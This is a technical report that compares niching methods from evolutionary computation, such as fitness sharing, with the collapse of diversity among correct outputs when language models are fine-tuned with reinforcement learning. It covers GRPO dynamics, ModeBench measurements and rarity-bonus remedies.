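# Niching methods from evolutionary computation and the behavioural diversity of fine-tuned models

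## Why fine-tuning narrows a model, and what niching was built to do

Evolutionary algorithms search for solutions to a problem by improving a collection of candidates through repeated selection and random change. The candidates tend to converge on one solution, even when the problem has several that are equally good. Niching methods, the first of which appeared in the 1970s and 1980s, modify these algorithms to maintain separate groups of candidates around different solutions.

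Reinforcement learning narrows language and image models in a similar way. Developers use it to fine-tune a trained model so that its outputs earn higher scores, and a model that could solve a problem in several ways before this training often uses only one afterwards. This loss of distinct acceptable outputs is usually called diversity collapse. Many remedies from 2025 and 2026 give a model extra reward for outputs unlike its others, and some of them are in effect old niching methods with new names. Researchers in evolutionary computation have studied niching methods for decades, including how they fail, so their results can be used to make predictions about fine-tuning.

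### Evolutionary algorithms and genetic drift

An evolutionary algorithm works on a population of candidate solutions. A function gives each candidate a score, called its fitness. In each round, or generation, selection copies fitter candidates more often than weaker ones, and variation then randomly alters the copies by changing parts of one (mutation) or mixing two (crossover). The best-known kind, the genetic algorithm, usually represents candidates as strings of bits. Fitness can be pictured as the height of a landscape over all possible solutions. In *Seeking Multiple Solutions*, a survey of the field, Li, Epitropakis and colleagues (2016) use "niche" for an area of this landscape with a single peak, and "species" for the part of the population living around it.

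Selection drives a population off the low peaks, but genetic drift makes it abandon one of two equally high peaks. Genetic drift is the population genetics term for changes in frequency caused by sampling chance alone. Suppose 100 candidates are split evenly between two equal peaks. The algorithm draws 100 parents at random for the next generation and happens to get 54 from one peak and 46 from the other. Nothing pulls the split back to 50–50, so the next draw starts from 54–46. The shares keep changing at random until one peak is empty, and mutation seldom repopulates a distant peak.

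In *Genetic Drift in Genetic Algorithm Selection Schemes*, Rogers and Prügel-Bennett calculated how fast a population loses variety by chance alone under neutral selection, which ignores fitness. If V is the variance in the number of copies a candidate leaves, a population of size P keeps on average a fraction 1 − V/(P − 1) of its fitness variance each generation. For ordinary sampling with replacement, this fraction is 1 − 1/P, so a population of 100 loses half its variance in about 69 generations and a population of 16 in about 11. The proof doesn't depend on what the numbers represent, so it should also apply to a label of 0 or 1 recording which of two equal peaks a candidate occupies (this extension is derived here; the paper treats only fitness).

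If every candidate left exactly one copy, V would be zero and there would be no drift. A "steady-state" algorithm, which replaces one random candidate at a time, drifts twice as fast as an ordinary one. Rogers and Prügel-Bennett also ran 50 candidates under weak selection on a toy problem where fitness is the number of ones in a bit string. The steady-state version lost its variance fastest and finished with a lower mean fitness. Drift therefore reduces quality as well as variety, because selection can only work on differences that still exist.

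### What niching was for

Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998) write in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited* that niching methods were developed to reduce this drift. According to Li and colleagues, the early designers mostly wanted to protect diversity so that the search would not stall, and finding several optima in one run was a byproduct that only later became the main goal. Having several optima is useful in engineering because a formula for the quality of a design usually leaves something out, such as how hard the part is to manufacture. A designer with four good candidates can fall back on the second if the first cannot be built.

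A niching method has to let each subpopulation converge on its own peak while keeping the subpopulations apart. *Niching in Evolution Strategies* (Shir, 2012) describes this as parallel convergence into multiple good solutions. Diversity alone isn't enough, since random points are very diverse but mostly useless. Fitness sharing, the most widely used method, divides each candidate's fitness according to how many similar candidates the population holds. In the example with two equal peaks, the 54 candidates on one side would score slightly less than the 46 on the other, so selection would push the split back towards even.

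### Reinforcement fine-tuning

Reinforcement fine-tuning changes the policy, which is the model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy. A checker or a second model assigns each rollout a reward, and training raises the probability of outputs whose reward was higher than expected. For mathematics and code, the reward is often 1 if a program finds the answer correct and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers call this variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

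Much of the work on diversity collapse builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt GRPO samples a group of K rollouts and scores them against each other. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, write the advantage of rollout i as

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + a small constant).

The sign of the advantage determines whether the update makes the rollout more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. In a group of 16 answers with four correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. All the correct answers get the same advantage, however much they differ. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.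 A common variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

Many training recipes add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model before fine-tuning. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, analyse the objective "expected reward minus β times the KL divergence", where β sets the strength of the penalty. Under the policy that maximises this objective, the probability of each output is its reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

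Researchers most often track the effects of training with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single sample is correct with probability P, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ. Pass@k averaged over many prompts can fall while single-answer accuracy rises. For example, if a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, and training makes it always solve the first and never the second, pass@1 rises from 0.30 to 0.50 while pass@16 falls from above 0.99 to 0.50. For a single prompt, though, pass@k depends only on P. A model that gives the same correct answer sixteen times gets a perfect score, so a model can lose its alternative answers without any drop in pass@k.

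### How a policy settles on one mode

The cause is visible in a stripped-down model of training. Fix one prompt and sort the possible outputs into modes, a mode being one distinct way of answering. Give each mode i an adjustable number zᵢ, its logit, and turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). If mode i earns reward rᵢ, the expected reward is r̄ = Σ pⱼrⱼ. Raising zᵢ increases pᵢ and takes probability from every mode in proportion to its share, and the derivative of r̄ with respect to zᵢ works out as

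pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

The bracketed term is the advantage. It is multiplied by pᵢ because the policy learns only from what it samples, and it samples common modes more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) restates the result in terms of ratios: during training, log(pᵢ/pⱼ) changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ, where aᵢ is the advantage of mode i.

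When rewards differ, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the best mode. However, the factor pᵢ in the gradient can favour a worse mode for a while. Suppose a common mode has probability 0.6 and reward 0.9, a rare mode has probability 0.1 and reward 1, and all other outputs fail and get reward 0. The mean reward is 0.64, and the gradients are 0.156 for the common mode and 0.036 for the rare one, so the common mode's lead grows even though its reward is lower. With exact gradients the rare mode would recover later, but with finite groups it may have stopped appearing in the samples by then.

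Fine-tuning can widen the gap between two modes even when they earn equal rewards. Suppose mode A has probability 0.4 and mode B 0.2, both are correct, and failures make up the remaining 0.4. The mean reward is 0.6, and the gradients are 0.16 for A and 0.08 for B, so A's logit rises twice as fast and its lead widens. Under fitness-proportional selection, by contrast, two equally fit niches keep the same expected ratio from one generation to the next, and only chance, known as genetic drift, moves them apart. A softmax policy adds a steady push towards whichever mode is already ahead. Fine-tuning should therefore lose equal modes faster than drift alone would, though this prediction is derived from the two formulas and nobody has measured it head to head.

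If A and B start out equally likely, sampling noise will favour one of them. One group of 16 might contain six copies of A and three of B, and A then receives twice the reinforcement. Lochab and colleagues tested this in a toy environment with three correct outputs, where they could see the whole distribution at every step. When the three started with equal probabilities, GRPO amplified whichever one happened to be over-represented and collapsed onto a single arbitrary output.

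Collapse among equally good answers takes place while the model still makes mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable even when rewards are equal, but their own formula supports a narrower claim, because once every output earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the ratios stop changing. Lochab and colleagues similarly point out that a policy that spreads itself evenly over all correct answers and a policy that repeats one of them both score the maximum on the objective, so neither has a gradient to follow.

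This narrowing can still run to completion. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, state that for an idealised policy with exact gradients, accuracy approaches 1 and the correct mode that starts with the most probability eventually takes all of the correct probability. The reason, worked out for this report in the case of one incorrect mode, is that the failure probability shrinks only in proportion to 1/time, which is slow enough for the leading mode's advantage to keep growing without bound, though ever more slowly.

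A mode that has become rare has little chance of coming back. In a group of K rollouts, a mode with probability far below 1/K will usually not appear, and Lochab and colleagues treat this as the point after which it cannot recover. A mode with a probability of 2% appears in about 28% of groups of 16 and 15% of groups of 8. d'Aliberti and colleagues also prove that the expected size of the update to a mode's logit shrinks to zero as the mode's probability does. A genetic algorithm has mutation as a separate source of novelty, but here the only source is the policy's own sampling, which produces less and less novelty as the policy narrows.

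Collapse is less certain under a KL penalty than talk of inevitability suggests. Gai and colleagues name two biases in the penalised objective. Their "reinforcement bias" is that a correct output gains probability in proportion to what it had in the base model. This preserves the balance between correct modes at the optimum, where the rule given above multiplies all correct outputs by the same factor, so a 3-to-1 ratio stays 3 to 1. Their "selection bias" is more harmful to diversity, and it arises because training credits only the correct outputs it happened to sample. Suppose two correct modes start at 0.3 and 0.1, failures make up the rest, and β is such that a credited output has its weight multiplied by ten. If training samples both modes, they end near 0.65 and 0.22. If it misses the rarer one, they end near 0.81 and 0.03, so a correct answer has lost most of its probability. Some experiments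 omit the penalty, including those of Lochab and colleagues, who set β to zero to isolate the effect of the reward.

### What ModeBench measured

Testing any of this on a real model requires a rule for when two correct answers count as different. d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark, ModeBench, with five kinds of task in which a program can decide this. The program that checks an answer also returns an identifier for its mode, and two correct answers share a mode exactly when their identifiers match, regardless of wording or spacing.

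- In graph colouring the model fills in the missing colours of a partly coloured graph so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The mode is the list of colours. The easiest level offers about 6 known modes per problem.
- In Countdown it combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 6 and 9 and a target of 18, both 3 + 6 + 9 and 6 × (9 ÷ 3) work. The mode is the structure of the expression, ignoring the order of terms in a sum or product (about 4.5 per problem).
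- In the Python task it writes a one-line function that returns a proper divisor for each of four numbers. The mode is the list of divisors returned (about 229 per problem).
- In MathIR it solves a linear equation by picking steps from a menu. The mode is the sequence of intermediate equations (5 per problem).
- In PantryPlan it chooses ingredients that satisfy nutritional limits. The mode is the set of ingredients (about 18 per problem).

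During ordinary training the reward is 1 for any correct answer, and the mode identifier plays no part in it.

The benchmark measures diversity only among correct answers. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the shares of correct answers in each mode, diversity is 1 − Σq², the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers belong to different modes. In ecology, this is called the Gini–Simpson index. It is 0 when every correct answer is the same and 1 − 1/m when the answers are spread evenly over m modes. The effective number of modes is 1/Σq². A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has a diversity of 0.18 and 1.22 effective modes. The formula doesn't include accuracy, which is an advantage over counting distinct correct answers, because that count also rises when a model gets more answers right. However, diversity is undefined for a prompt with fewer than two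 correct answers, so comparisons before and after training can use somewhat different sets of prompts.

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, on the easiest level of each task. They used GRPO, Dr. GRPO and a third method called MaxRL, with groups of 16 rollouts and five random seeds, and tested on 128 prompts that training had not touched. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and task. In the Python task the untrained model had solved 73 of the 128 test prompts in more than one way, and after Dr. GRPO the number was as low as 22. Across model sizes, the number of correct modes beyond the first in eight samples fell by 98–99% for a model of half a billion parameters and by 42–72% for the two larger ones.

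Before training, the half-billion-parameter model almost always gave eight different strings when sampled eight times on a Python prompt. Later in training with Dr. GRPO, it gave eight copies of one string, in all five seeds. Only 1.5% of the Python training groups contained both right and wrong answers, so the rest produced no advantage and no learning. This fits the derivation above and extends it a little. Identical rollouts earn identical rewards, so a policy that has collapsed onto a wrong answer is as stuck as one that has collapsed onto a right one.

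More sampling during training barely increased diversity. Averaged over the five tasks, this model ended with a diversity of 0.004. Training for 50% longer gave 0.013, and using groups of 24 instead of 16 gave 0.008. The small gain from larger groups is unsurprising, because they lower the 1/K threshold only from about 6% to about 4%.

The signal was weaker and less uniform on standard mathematics benchmarks, which treat all derivations of the right final answer as the same. After Dr. GRPO, pass@32 fell on four of the six benchmarks, most clearly on the AMC23 competition problems (from 0.875 to 0.767), and rose slightly on the other two.

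The same team tested seven commercial and open frontier models that were available in September 2026, with no further training. They averaged from 1.17 effective modes (Claude Opus 5) to 1.47 (DeepSeek V4 Pro), though leaving out MathIR raises the top value to 1.58. On the third level of graph colouring, all 1,024 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol were valid, but 95.1% of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical, compared with about 19% if the answers were spread evenly over the valid colourings. Even after 512 samples per problem, the same model had produced between one and four Python modes on average, out of several hundred.

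These figures come from finished models with no earlier checkpoint for comparison, so they can't show how much of the concentration came from reinforcement learning. The prompts, which demand exactly one answer, also affect the results. Removing a hint about solution steps from the harder MathIR prompts raised the average number of modes among eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol by almost one. The before-and-after comparisons on the Qwen models are better evidence that training itself narrows a model.

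### How far the comparison carries

The table sets out which parts of the two processes correspond.

| Evolutionary algorithm | Reinforcement fine-tuning |
| --- | --- |
| Population | Group of rollouts for one prompt |
| Fitness | Reward |
| Niche | Mode |
| Selection | Update weighted by the advantage |
| Mutation and crossover | Random sampling from the policy |
| Genetic drift | Chance differences in mode counts, which later updates amplify |

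The first row is the loosest comparison. A candidate that survives selection passes unchanged into the next generation, whatever happens to the others, whereas a group lasts for only one update and leaves its effects in the model's weights. The same weights also produce every mode, so an update that makes one answer more likely shifts the others too, in ways the derivation leaves out by giving each mode its own independent logit.

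Fine-tuning groups are also small, often 8 to 16 rollouts per prompt, while a ModeBench Python problem has more than two hundred modes on average. Sareni and Krähenbühl, by contrast, tested niching methods with 100 candidates on landscapes with five peaks, or 20 candidates per peak. With so few rollouts, a method that compares the members of a group with one another has very little to compare, and it can't protect a mode that isn't in the group.

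Finally, a genetic algorithm searches the same landscape in every generation, whereas each prompt has its own niches. In the ModeBench runs, the policy trained on each of 384 prompts eight times, for 128 rollouts per prompt, which gave feedback little time to act on any one prompt. The collapse was also measured on test prompts that were not used in training, so feedback on those prompts can't have caused it. The shared weights must have carried the narrowing over from the training prompts, and neither the softmax derivation nor the theory of genetic drift includes that effect.

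## Fitness sharing and the balance it reaches

John Holland, a founder of the study of genetic algorithms, first proposed that similar candidates should share their fitness. David Goldberg and Jon Richardson turned the idea into a working method in 1987. The method is modelled on ecology, where a habitat supplies a limited amount of food, so each animal gets less as more of its own kind move in. *The Nature of Niching* (Horn, 1997) explains that dividing a finite resource among competing organisms limits the size of the population that depends on it. Fitness sharing treats the height of a peak as the resource and the candidates around it as the consumers.

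### The formula

A candidate i with fitness fᵢ enters selection with the shared fitness

fᵢ / mᵢ,

where mᵢ is its niche count. To find the niche count, the algorithm measures the distance dᵢⱼ from candidate i to every candidate j in the population, including itself. It turns each distance into a sharing value between 0 and 1 and adds the values up:

mᵢ = Σⱼ sh(dᵢⱼ), with sh(d) = 1 − (d/σ)^α if d is below σ, and 0 otherwise.

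Here σ is the niche radius and α controls how the sharing value falls with distance. The usual choice, α = 1, gives the triangular sharing function, which falls linearly from 1 to 0.

Suppose the radius is 10 and a candidate of fitness 0.92 has three neighbours at distances 2, 5 and 14. Its niche count is 1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0 = 2.3, so its shared fitness is 0.92 / 2.3 = 0.40. A candidate with no neighbours inside its radius has a niche count of 1 and keeps its full fitness.

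Fitness sharing compares every pair of candidates, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the population size. Sareni and Krähenbühl point out that this matters little when the fitness function is slow to compute. In fine-tuning, a group of 16 rollouts has only 120 pairs.

### Where the population settles

If 12 candidates all sit exactly on the summits of two peaks, with heights 1 and 0.5 and further apart than the niche radius, each candidate's niche count is the number of candidates on its peak. With 10 on the high peak and 2 on the low one, the shared fitnesses are 1/10 = 0.1 and 0.5/2 = 0.25, so selection favours the low peak. With 8 and 4, they are 1/8 and 0.5/4, both 0.125, so selection favours neither. In general, the population settles when the number of candidates on each peak is proportional to the peak's height. Sareni and Krähenbühl treat this "proportionally populated"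 distribution as the ideal and grade niching methods by how far they deviate from it.

The correction is fast under fitness-proportional selection, in which a candidate's expected number of copies is proportional to its shared fitness. If n candidates occupy a peak of height f, their shared fitnesses add up to n × f/n = f, whatever n is. Ignoring mutation and crossover, a population split 11 and 1 between the two peaks therefore has an expected split of 8 and 4 in the next generation. Sampling errors don't build up as they do in genetic drift, because each generation is a fresh draw around the same average as long as no peak has become empty.

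A new generation can still miss a peak by chance. If its 12 candidates are drawn independently, they all land on the high peak with probability (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, so the low peak lasts about 130 generations on average. With 24 candidates, it lasts about 17,000. *Niching methods for genetic algorithms* (Mahfoud, 1995) derives more general results, including lower bounds on the population needed to keep a given number of niches with a chosen probability.

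Making selection less random also helps. Sareni and Krähenbühl compared three selection schemes on their five-peak landscapes, and stochastic universal selection performed best. It spaces its draws evenly, so each candidate gets close to its expected number of copies. It still performed best when they cut the population from 100 to 30.

### Fitness scaling

Real candidates also occupy the slopes, and plain sharing can make a slope more attractive than the summit. A candidate at 80% of the peak's height with a niche count of 2 has a shared fitness of 0.4, while one on the summit with a niche count of 4 has only 0.25. The usual remedy is to raise fitness to a power b before dividing:

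fᵢ^b / mᵢ.

With b = 4 the two scores become 0.20 and 0.25, and the summit wins.

Scaling also changes how the population divides between peaks, because the number of candidates on each peak at balance is now proportional to f^b. For the peaks of heights 1 and 0.5, the 12 candidates split 8 and 4 without scaling, 9.6 and 2.4 with b = 2, and 11.3 and 0.7 with b = 4. With b = 4, the low peak's share is less than one candidate, so it will soon be empty.

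Sareni and Krähenbühl describe choosing the power b as a compromise. A high power lets a few very fit candidates take over before sharing can take effect, while a low one leaves the population too spread out to locate the peaks. They recommend varying the power during the search. On deceptive problems, where inferior peaks draw the search away from the best ones, sharing without scaling can fail altogether.

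### The same balance for a policy

A policy has no headcount, but the probability pᵢ of mode i can take the place of the niche count. Suppose training divides the reward rᵢ by pᵢ^a, where a sets the strength of the correction, and treats the divisor as a constant when it computes the gradient. In the softmax model, where ordinary training gives logit zᵢ the gradient pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), the gradient becomes

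pᵢ (rᵢ/pᵢ^a − the policy's average of r/p^a).

For the modes that keep some probability, this vanishes only when rᵢ/pᵢ^a is the same for all of them, which means

pᵢ is proportional to rᵢ^(1/a).

At a = 1, the policy samples each mode in proportion to its reward, which is the same balance the evolutionary population reaches. Sinha and colleagues proved this case and named the method inverse probability scaling. This report derives the general rule that a weaker correction (a < 1) acts like fitness scaling with b = 1/a. For rewards of 1 and 0.5, the shares are 67% and 33% at a = 1, and 80% and 20% at a = ½. When all correct answers earn the same reward, every positive a gives an even split.

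At a = 1 the gradient simplifies to rᵢ − pᵢΣrⱼ. In the earlier example of two correct modes with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, this changes the gradients from 0.16 and 0.08 to 0.2 and 0.6, so the rarer mode catches up.

The method works only if the divisor is treated as a constant when computing the gradient. With a = 1, the expected scaled reward is Σ pᵢ × rᵢ/pᵢ = Σ rᵢ, which is the same for every policy that covers all the modes, so differentiating through the divisor would give a gradient of zero.

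Exact matches are rare when outcomes vary continuously, so *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) replaces the frequency of each outcome with a sum of similarities to the other rollouts in the group. It divides each reward by that sum before GRPO computes its advantages. This is the 1987 formula with a bell-shaped sharing function instead of a triangular one.

Shekhawat and colleagues also proved that if the divisor is the policy's exact probability density, the only stationary policy is the reward-proportional one. Their proof uses a quantity that equals, up to a constant, the policy's KL divergence from this target, and that falls throughout training until the policy reaches it. The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that its updates have no sampling noise. They say they haven't shown convergence for training in general.

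They tested the balance on a simple navigation task. An agent starts in one corner of a square, moves only up and to the right, and receives a reward that depends on where it stops. The reward has four equally high peaks. The results below are averaged over five random seeds.

| Method | Share of stops at each peak | Mean reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 100% at one peak | 6.96 |
| GRPO with shared rewards | 24–26% | 4.59 |
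| GFlowNet | 19–32% | 3.44 |

A GFlowNet is a model trained with a different objective, designed to sample outcomes in proportion to reward.

Mean reward drops even though all four peaks are equally good, because a policy that samples in exact proportion to reward must also stop on the slopes below the summits. The published shape of the peaks implies a maximum reward of about 7.1 and an average of about 3.5 for an exactly proportional policy. The policy with shared rewards averaged 4.59, so it stayed closer to the summits than the theory prescribes, although it divided its stops almost evenly among the peaks.

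Sinha and colleagues note that a KL penalty shifts the balance, so that the policy settles between the reward-proportional distribution and the reference model, depending on the strength of the penalty.

### What a small group cannot hold

In practice, training has to estimate each pᵢ from a group of K rollouts. Suppose a program can tell exactly which rollouts belong to the same mode, so that the niche count is simply the number of rollouts in that mode. Whenever mode i appears in a group, its rollouts collect rᵢ between them. It appears with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K, and the expected number of its rollouts is Kpᵢ. The expected shared reward of one rollout in mode i is therefore

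rᵢ (1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K) / (K pᵢ).

If the mode usually has several rollouts in the group, this is close to rᵢ/(Kpᵢ), and sharing works as in the theory. If the mode is very rare, its one rollout usually shares with no others and receives the full rᵢ, which is the most it can receive. A mode j that fills nearly the whole group still receives about rⱼ/K per rollout. A rare mode can therefore grow beside a dominant one only if its reward exceeds about 1/K of the dominant mode's reward.

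With K = 8 and rewards of 1 and 0.1, sharing loses the weaker mode. If one rollout in a group comes from that mode, it gets 0.1 and each of the other seven gets 1/7, or about 0.143. The weak rollout is below the group average of 0.1375, so the update makes it less likely. Two weak rollouts fall further below the average, with 0.05 each against about 0.167 for the others. Groups without the weaker mode produce no update, because all their shared rewards are equal. No group makes the weaker mode more likely, although exact proportionality would give it 9% of the probability.

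When the baseline is the group's own mean, as in GRPO, the exact threshold is 1/(K − 1). Equivalently, the mode's proportional share of the group must exceed one rollout. In the example, the share is 8 × 0.1/1.1 = 0.73 rollouts, which is too small. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of each advantage but not its sign, so it doesn't move the threshold.

Modes just above the threshold survive, but with less than their proportional share. The following figures are calculated for two modes and groups of 8, with the group mean subtracted and no division by the standard deviation.

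| Reward of weaker mode (the other earns 1) | Proportional share | Share with groups of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0% |

The threshold matters for graded rewards, such as scores from a model trained on human preferences, but not for right-or-wrong rewards, because all correct modes receive the same reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, the problem is that small groups miss rare modes altogether. A group of K gives the reward term of mode i only a fraction 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K of the strength it would have if calculated from the exact probabilities. With groups of 8, that is 57% for a mode with a probability of 10%, and 0.8% for one with a probability of 0.1%. Sharing therefore stops common modes from outgrowing the less common ones that still appear in samples, but it does little for modes that have nearly vanished.

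A mode that goes unsampled is less likely to be lost from a policy than from a population. If no candidate in a generation occupies a peak, only mutation or crossover can refill it. In a policy, the advantages in a group add up to zero, so in the softmax model the logit of a mode that didn't appear doesn't change, and the policy can still sample that mode in the next group. Mahfoud's extinction times therefore probably overstate the risk to a policy whose group size equals the population size.

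Sinha and colleagues varied the group size on a task from HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with many valid answers. A language model proposes causal graphs that fit a set of observations, and the score is the fraction of all valid graphs that it finds. Ordinary GRPO scored 16.0%. Inverse probability scaling hardly improved on that with groups of 4 (17.6%), but it reached 27.5% with groups of 8 and 41.0% with groups of 16, a rise that fits the derivation.

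The score didn't rise steadily with group size. It fell to 32.1% with groups of 32 and was 36.5% with groups of 64. Sinha and colleagues attribute the problem to extreme weights. An outcome that appears once in a group of 64, for example, has its reward multiplied by 64. They limit the weights by setting a minimum for the estimated probability. With groups of 8, a minimum of 20% cuts the largest multiplier from 8 to 5, and it raised the score from 27.5% to 42.0%. With groups of 32, the same minimum lowered the score to 25.6%. The best group size and the best minimum evidently depend on each other, and the bias-variance trade-off that Sinha and colleagues propose doesn't explain such an irregular pattern.

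### When niches overlap

So far the two modes have had nothing in common. If the sharing value between two peaks is s instead of zero, candidates on one peak also raise the niche counts on the other. Suppose N candidates occupy a peak of height f₁ and a single newcomer arrives on a lower peak of height f₂. In a large population the newcomer's niche count is about sN, while the others have about N. The newcomer has the higher shared fitness only if

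s < f₂/f₁.

Goldberg and Kalyanmoy Deb published this condition in 1989. *Supplemental information for Ecological Theory Provides Insights into Evolutionary Computation* shows that it is equivalent to the ecological rule that two species coexist if each can increase when it is rare. For peaks of heights 1 and 0.5, s must be below 0.5, so with a triangular sharing function the peaks must be more than half a niche radius apart. Overlap below this limit still reduces the weaker peak's share. With s = 0.25, the 12 candidates from the earlier example settle at about 9.3 and 2.7 instead of 8 and 4.

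Horn mapped the boundary between pairs of niches that survive together and pairs in which one displaces the other. Even with strong selection and heavy overlap between niches, the population quickly reached a stable mixture and kept it. It gradually became less able to maintain this mixture as overlap and differences in fitness grew.

Three or more overlapping niches are harder to analyse. Horn studied them under resource sharing, a related scheme in which candidates split explicit rewards, such as the credit for classifying an example correctly. The balance could take a lot of computation to calculate and was hard to reach through selection.

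A rare mode needs a higher raw reward to match a dominant one when the two overlap, and a higher one still when the group is also small. For one rollout of the rare mode beside K − 1 rollouts of the dominant one, the shared rewards are equal when the ratio of the rare mode's raw reward to the dominant mode's is (1 + s(K − 1)) / (K − 1 + s). With groups of 8 and no overlap, this gives the earlier threshold of 1/7, or 14%. With s = 0.25, the threshold is 38% in groups of 8 and about 25% in very large groups. A bell-shaped sharing function like the one Shekhawat and colleagues use never reaches zero, so every pair of modes overlaps at least slightly, by an amount that depends on the chosen radius.

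### Proven benefits and risks

The balance is where a population would settle, but the algorithm may not reach it. Oliveto, Sudholt and Zarges (2019), in *On the benefits and risks of using fitness sharing for multimodal optimisation*, determined whether it does on the TwoMax problem. A candidate is a string of n bits, and its fitness is the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger. The two best solutions, all ones and all zeros, are as far apart as possible. Earlier work had proved that an evolutionary algorithm with a realistic population size and no diversity mechanism fails to find both efficiently.

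In each round, the algorithm copies randomly chosen parents, flips each bit of each copy with probability 1/n, and keeps the candidates with the highest shared fitness among parents and offspring. The distance between two candidates is the difference in how many ones they contain, and the niche radius is n/2.

With two parents and one offspring per round, a search with fitness sharing ends up with both parents on the same solution more than half the time. Reaching the other solution from there takes an expected time of order n^(n/2), which is impractical for all but tiny problems. Two independent searches without sharing find both solutions exactly half the time, so sharing does harm here. In 1,000 runs with 100 bits, the search with sharing found both solutions in 23%.

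With three or more parents and one offspring per round, the algorithm always finds both solutions, in expected time at most of order μn log n, where μ is the number of parents. It succeeds even when the whole population starts by climbing the same slope, because sharing eventually favours candidates that move back down. Suppose, with 100 bits, two candidates have reached all zeros and a third has 10 ones. A new offspring with 11 ones has a lower fitness than the third candidate (89 against 90), but it is slightly further from the two at all zeros. Its shared fitness is therefore higher (25.141 against 25.140), so it survives and the third candidate is removed. Repeated steps like this take a candidate down one slope and up the other.

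Producing many offspring at once can destroy a niche. If many of them come from one cluster of candidates, the niche counts of all its members rise together, and the whole cluster can fall below the cut-off for survival. With 10 parents, every run succeeded with up to 4 offspring per round, but only 84% succeeded with 8, 3% with 9 and none with 10.

Another version of sharing avoids the failure that occurs with two parents by choosing the set of survivors with the highest total shared fitness. Oliveto and colleagues know of no efficient way to find that set without comparing all the possible sets, of which there are 184,756 for 10 parents and 10 offspring.

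The extinction of whole clusters depends on a strict cut-off, where a tiny difference in shared fitness determines which candidates survive. A policy update has no such cut-off. It lowers the probability of a crowded mode by a limited amount, and the next group gives new counts. Fine-tuning with small steps should therefore avoid this failure, although a large enough step could push a crowded mode's probability well below its balance point before the next group is counted.

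## Rarity bonuses in language model fine-tuning

Fitness sharing divides a candidate's score by the number of similar candidates. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 do much the same to rollouts. They differ in what they count as similar, whether they count wrong answers, and at which step of the calculation they apply the count. The step matters because GRPO turns rewards into advantages, which are negative for below-average rollouts. Dividing advantages by the count therefore weakens the penalty for common below-average rollouts as well as the reinforcement of common above-average ones.

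### Uniqueness-Aware RL

In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sample eight rollouts per problem and use a second language model, the judge, to cluster them by solution strategy. For the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0, two solutions that use the quadratic formula belong in the same cluster even if one shows more working, while a solution by factoring belongs in a different one. The judge is a larger model from the same family as the model being trained, such as a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

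If f is the number of rollouts in a rollout's cluster, its new advantage is

(1 / f^a) × (its GRPO advantage),

where a lies between 0 and 1, and a = 0 gives back ordinary GRPO. The cluster size f is a niche count with an all-or-nothing sharing function, equal to 1 inside the cluster and 0 outside it. Hu and colleagues don't mention fitness sharing. They relate their method to novelty search and quality-diversity algorithms, two later families of evolutionary methods that reward unusual behaviour.

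They trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B on problems from mathematics, physics and medicine. The main baseline, SimpleRL, is GRPO without the weighting. They measured AUC@K, the average height of the pass@k curve between k = 1 and k = K. The results for Qwen2.5-7B follow. HLE refers to the text-only mathematics questions in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam.

| Test set | K | Before training | GRPO | Uniqueness-Aware RL |
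| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 64 | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.160 |
| | 256 | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.335 |
| HLE | 64 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.138 |
| | 256 | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| Physics | 64 | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
| | 256 | 0.322 | 0.304 | 0.347 |
| Medicine | 64 | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.564 |
| | 256 | 0.682 | 0.686 | 0.690 |

Uniqueness-Aware RL beat GRPO in every row and beat the untrained model everywhere except on HLE at K = 256, where the two tied. On Qwen3-8B, Hu and colleagues also compared it with DAPO, which changes GRPO's clipping and sampling rules, and Forking Token, which concentrates updates on the tokens where the model is least certain. On HLE at K = 64, Uniqueness-Aware RL scored 0.217, Forking Token 0.205, DAPO 0.201 and GRPO 0.190.

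These gains are modest, and the tables have no error bars. The two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, contain 60 problems, so the 0.044 lead over GRPO at K = 64 amounts to fewer than three problems.

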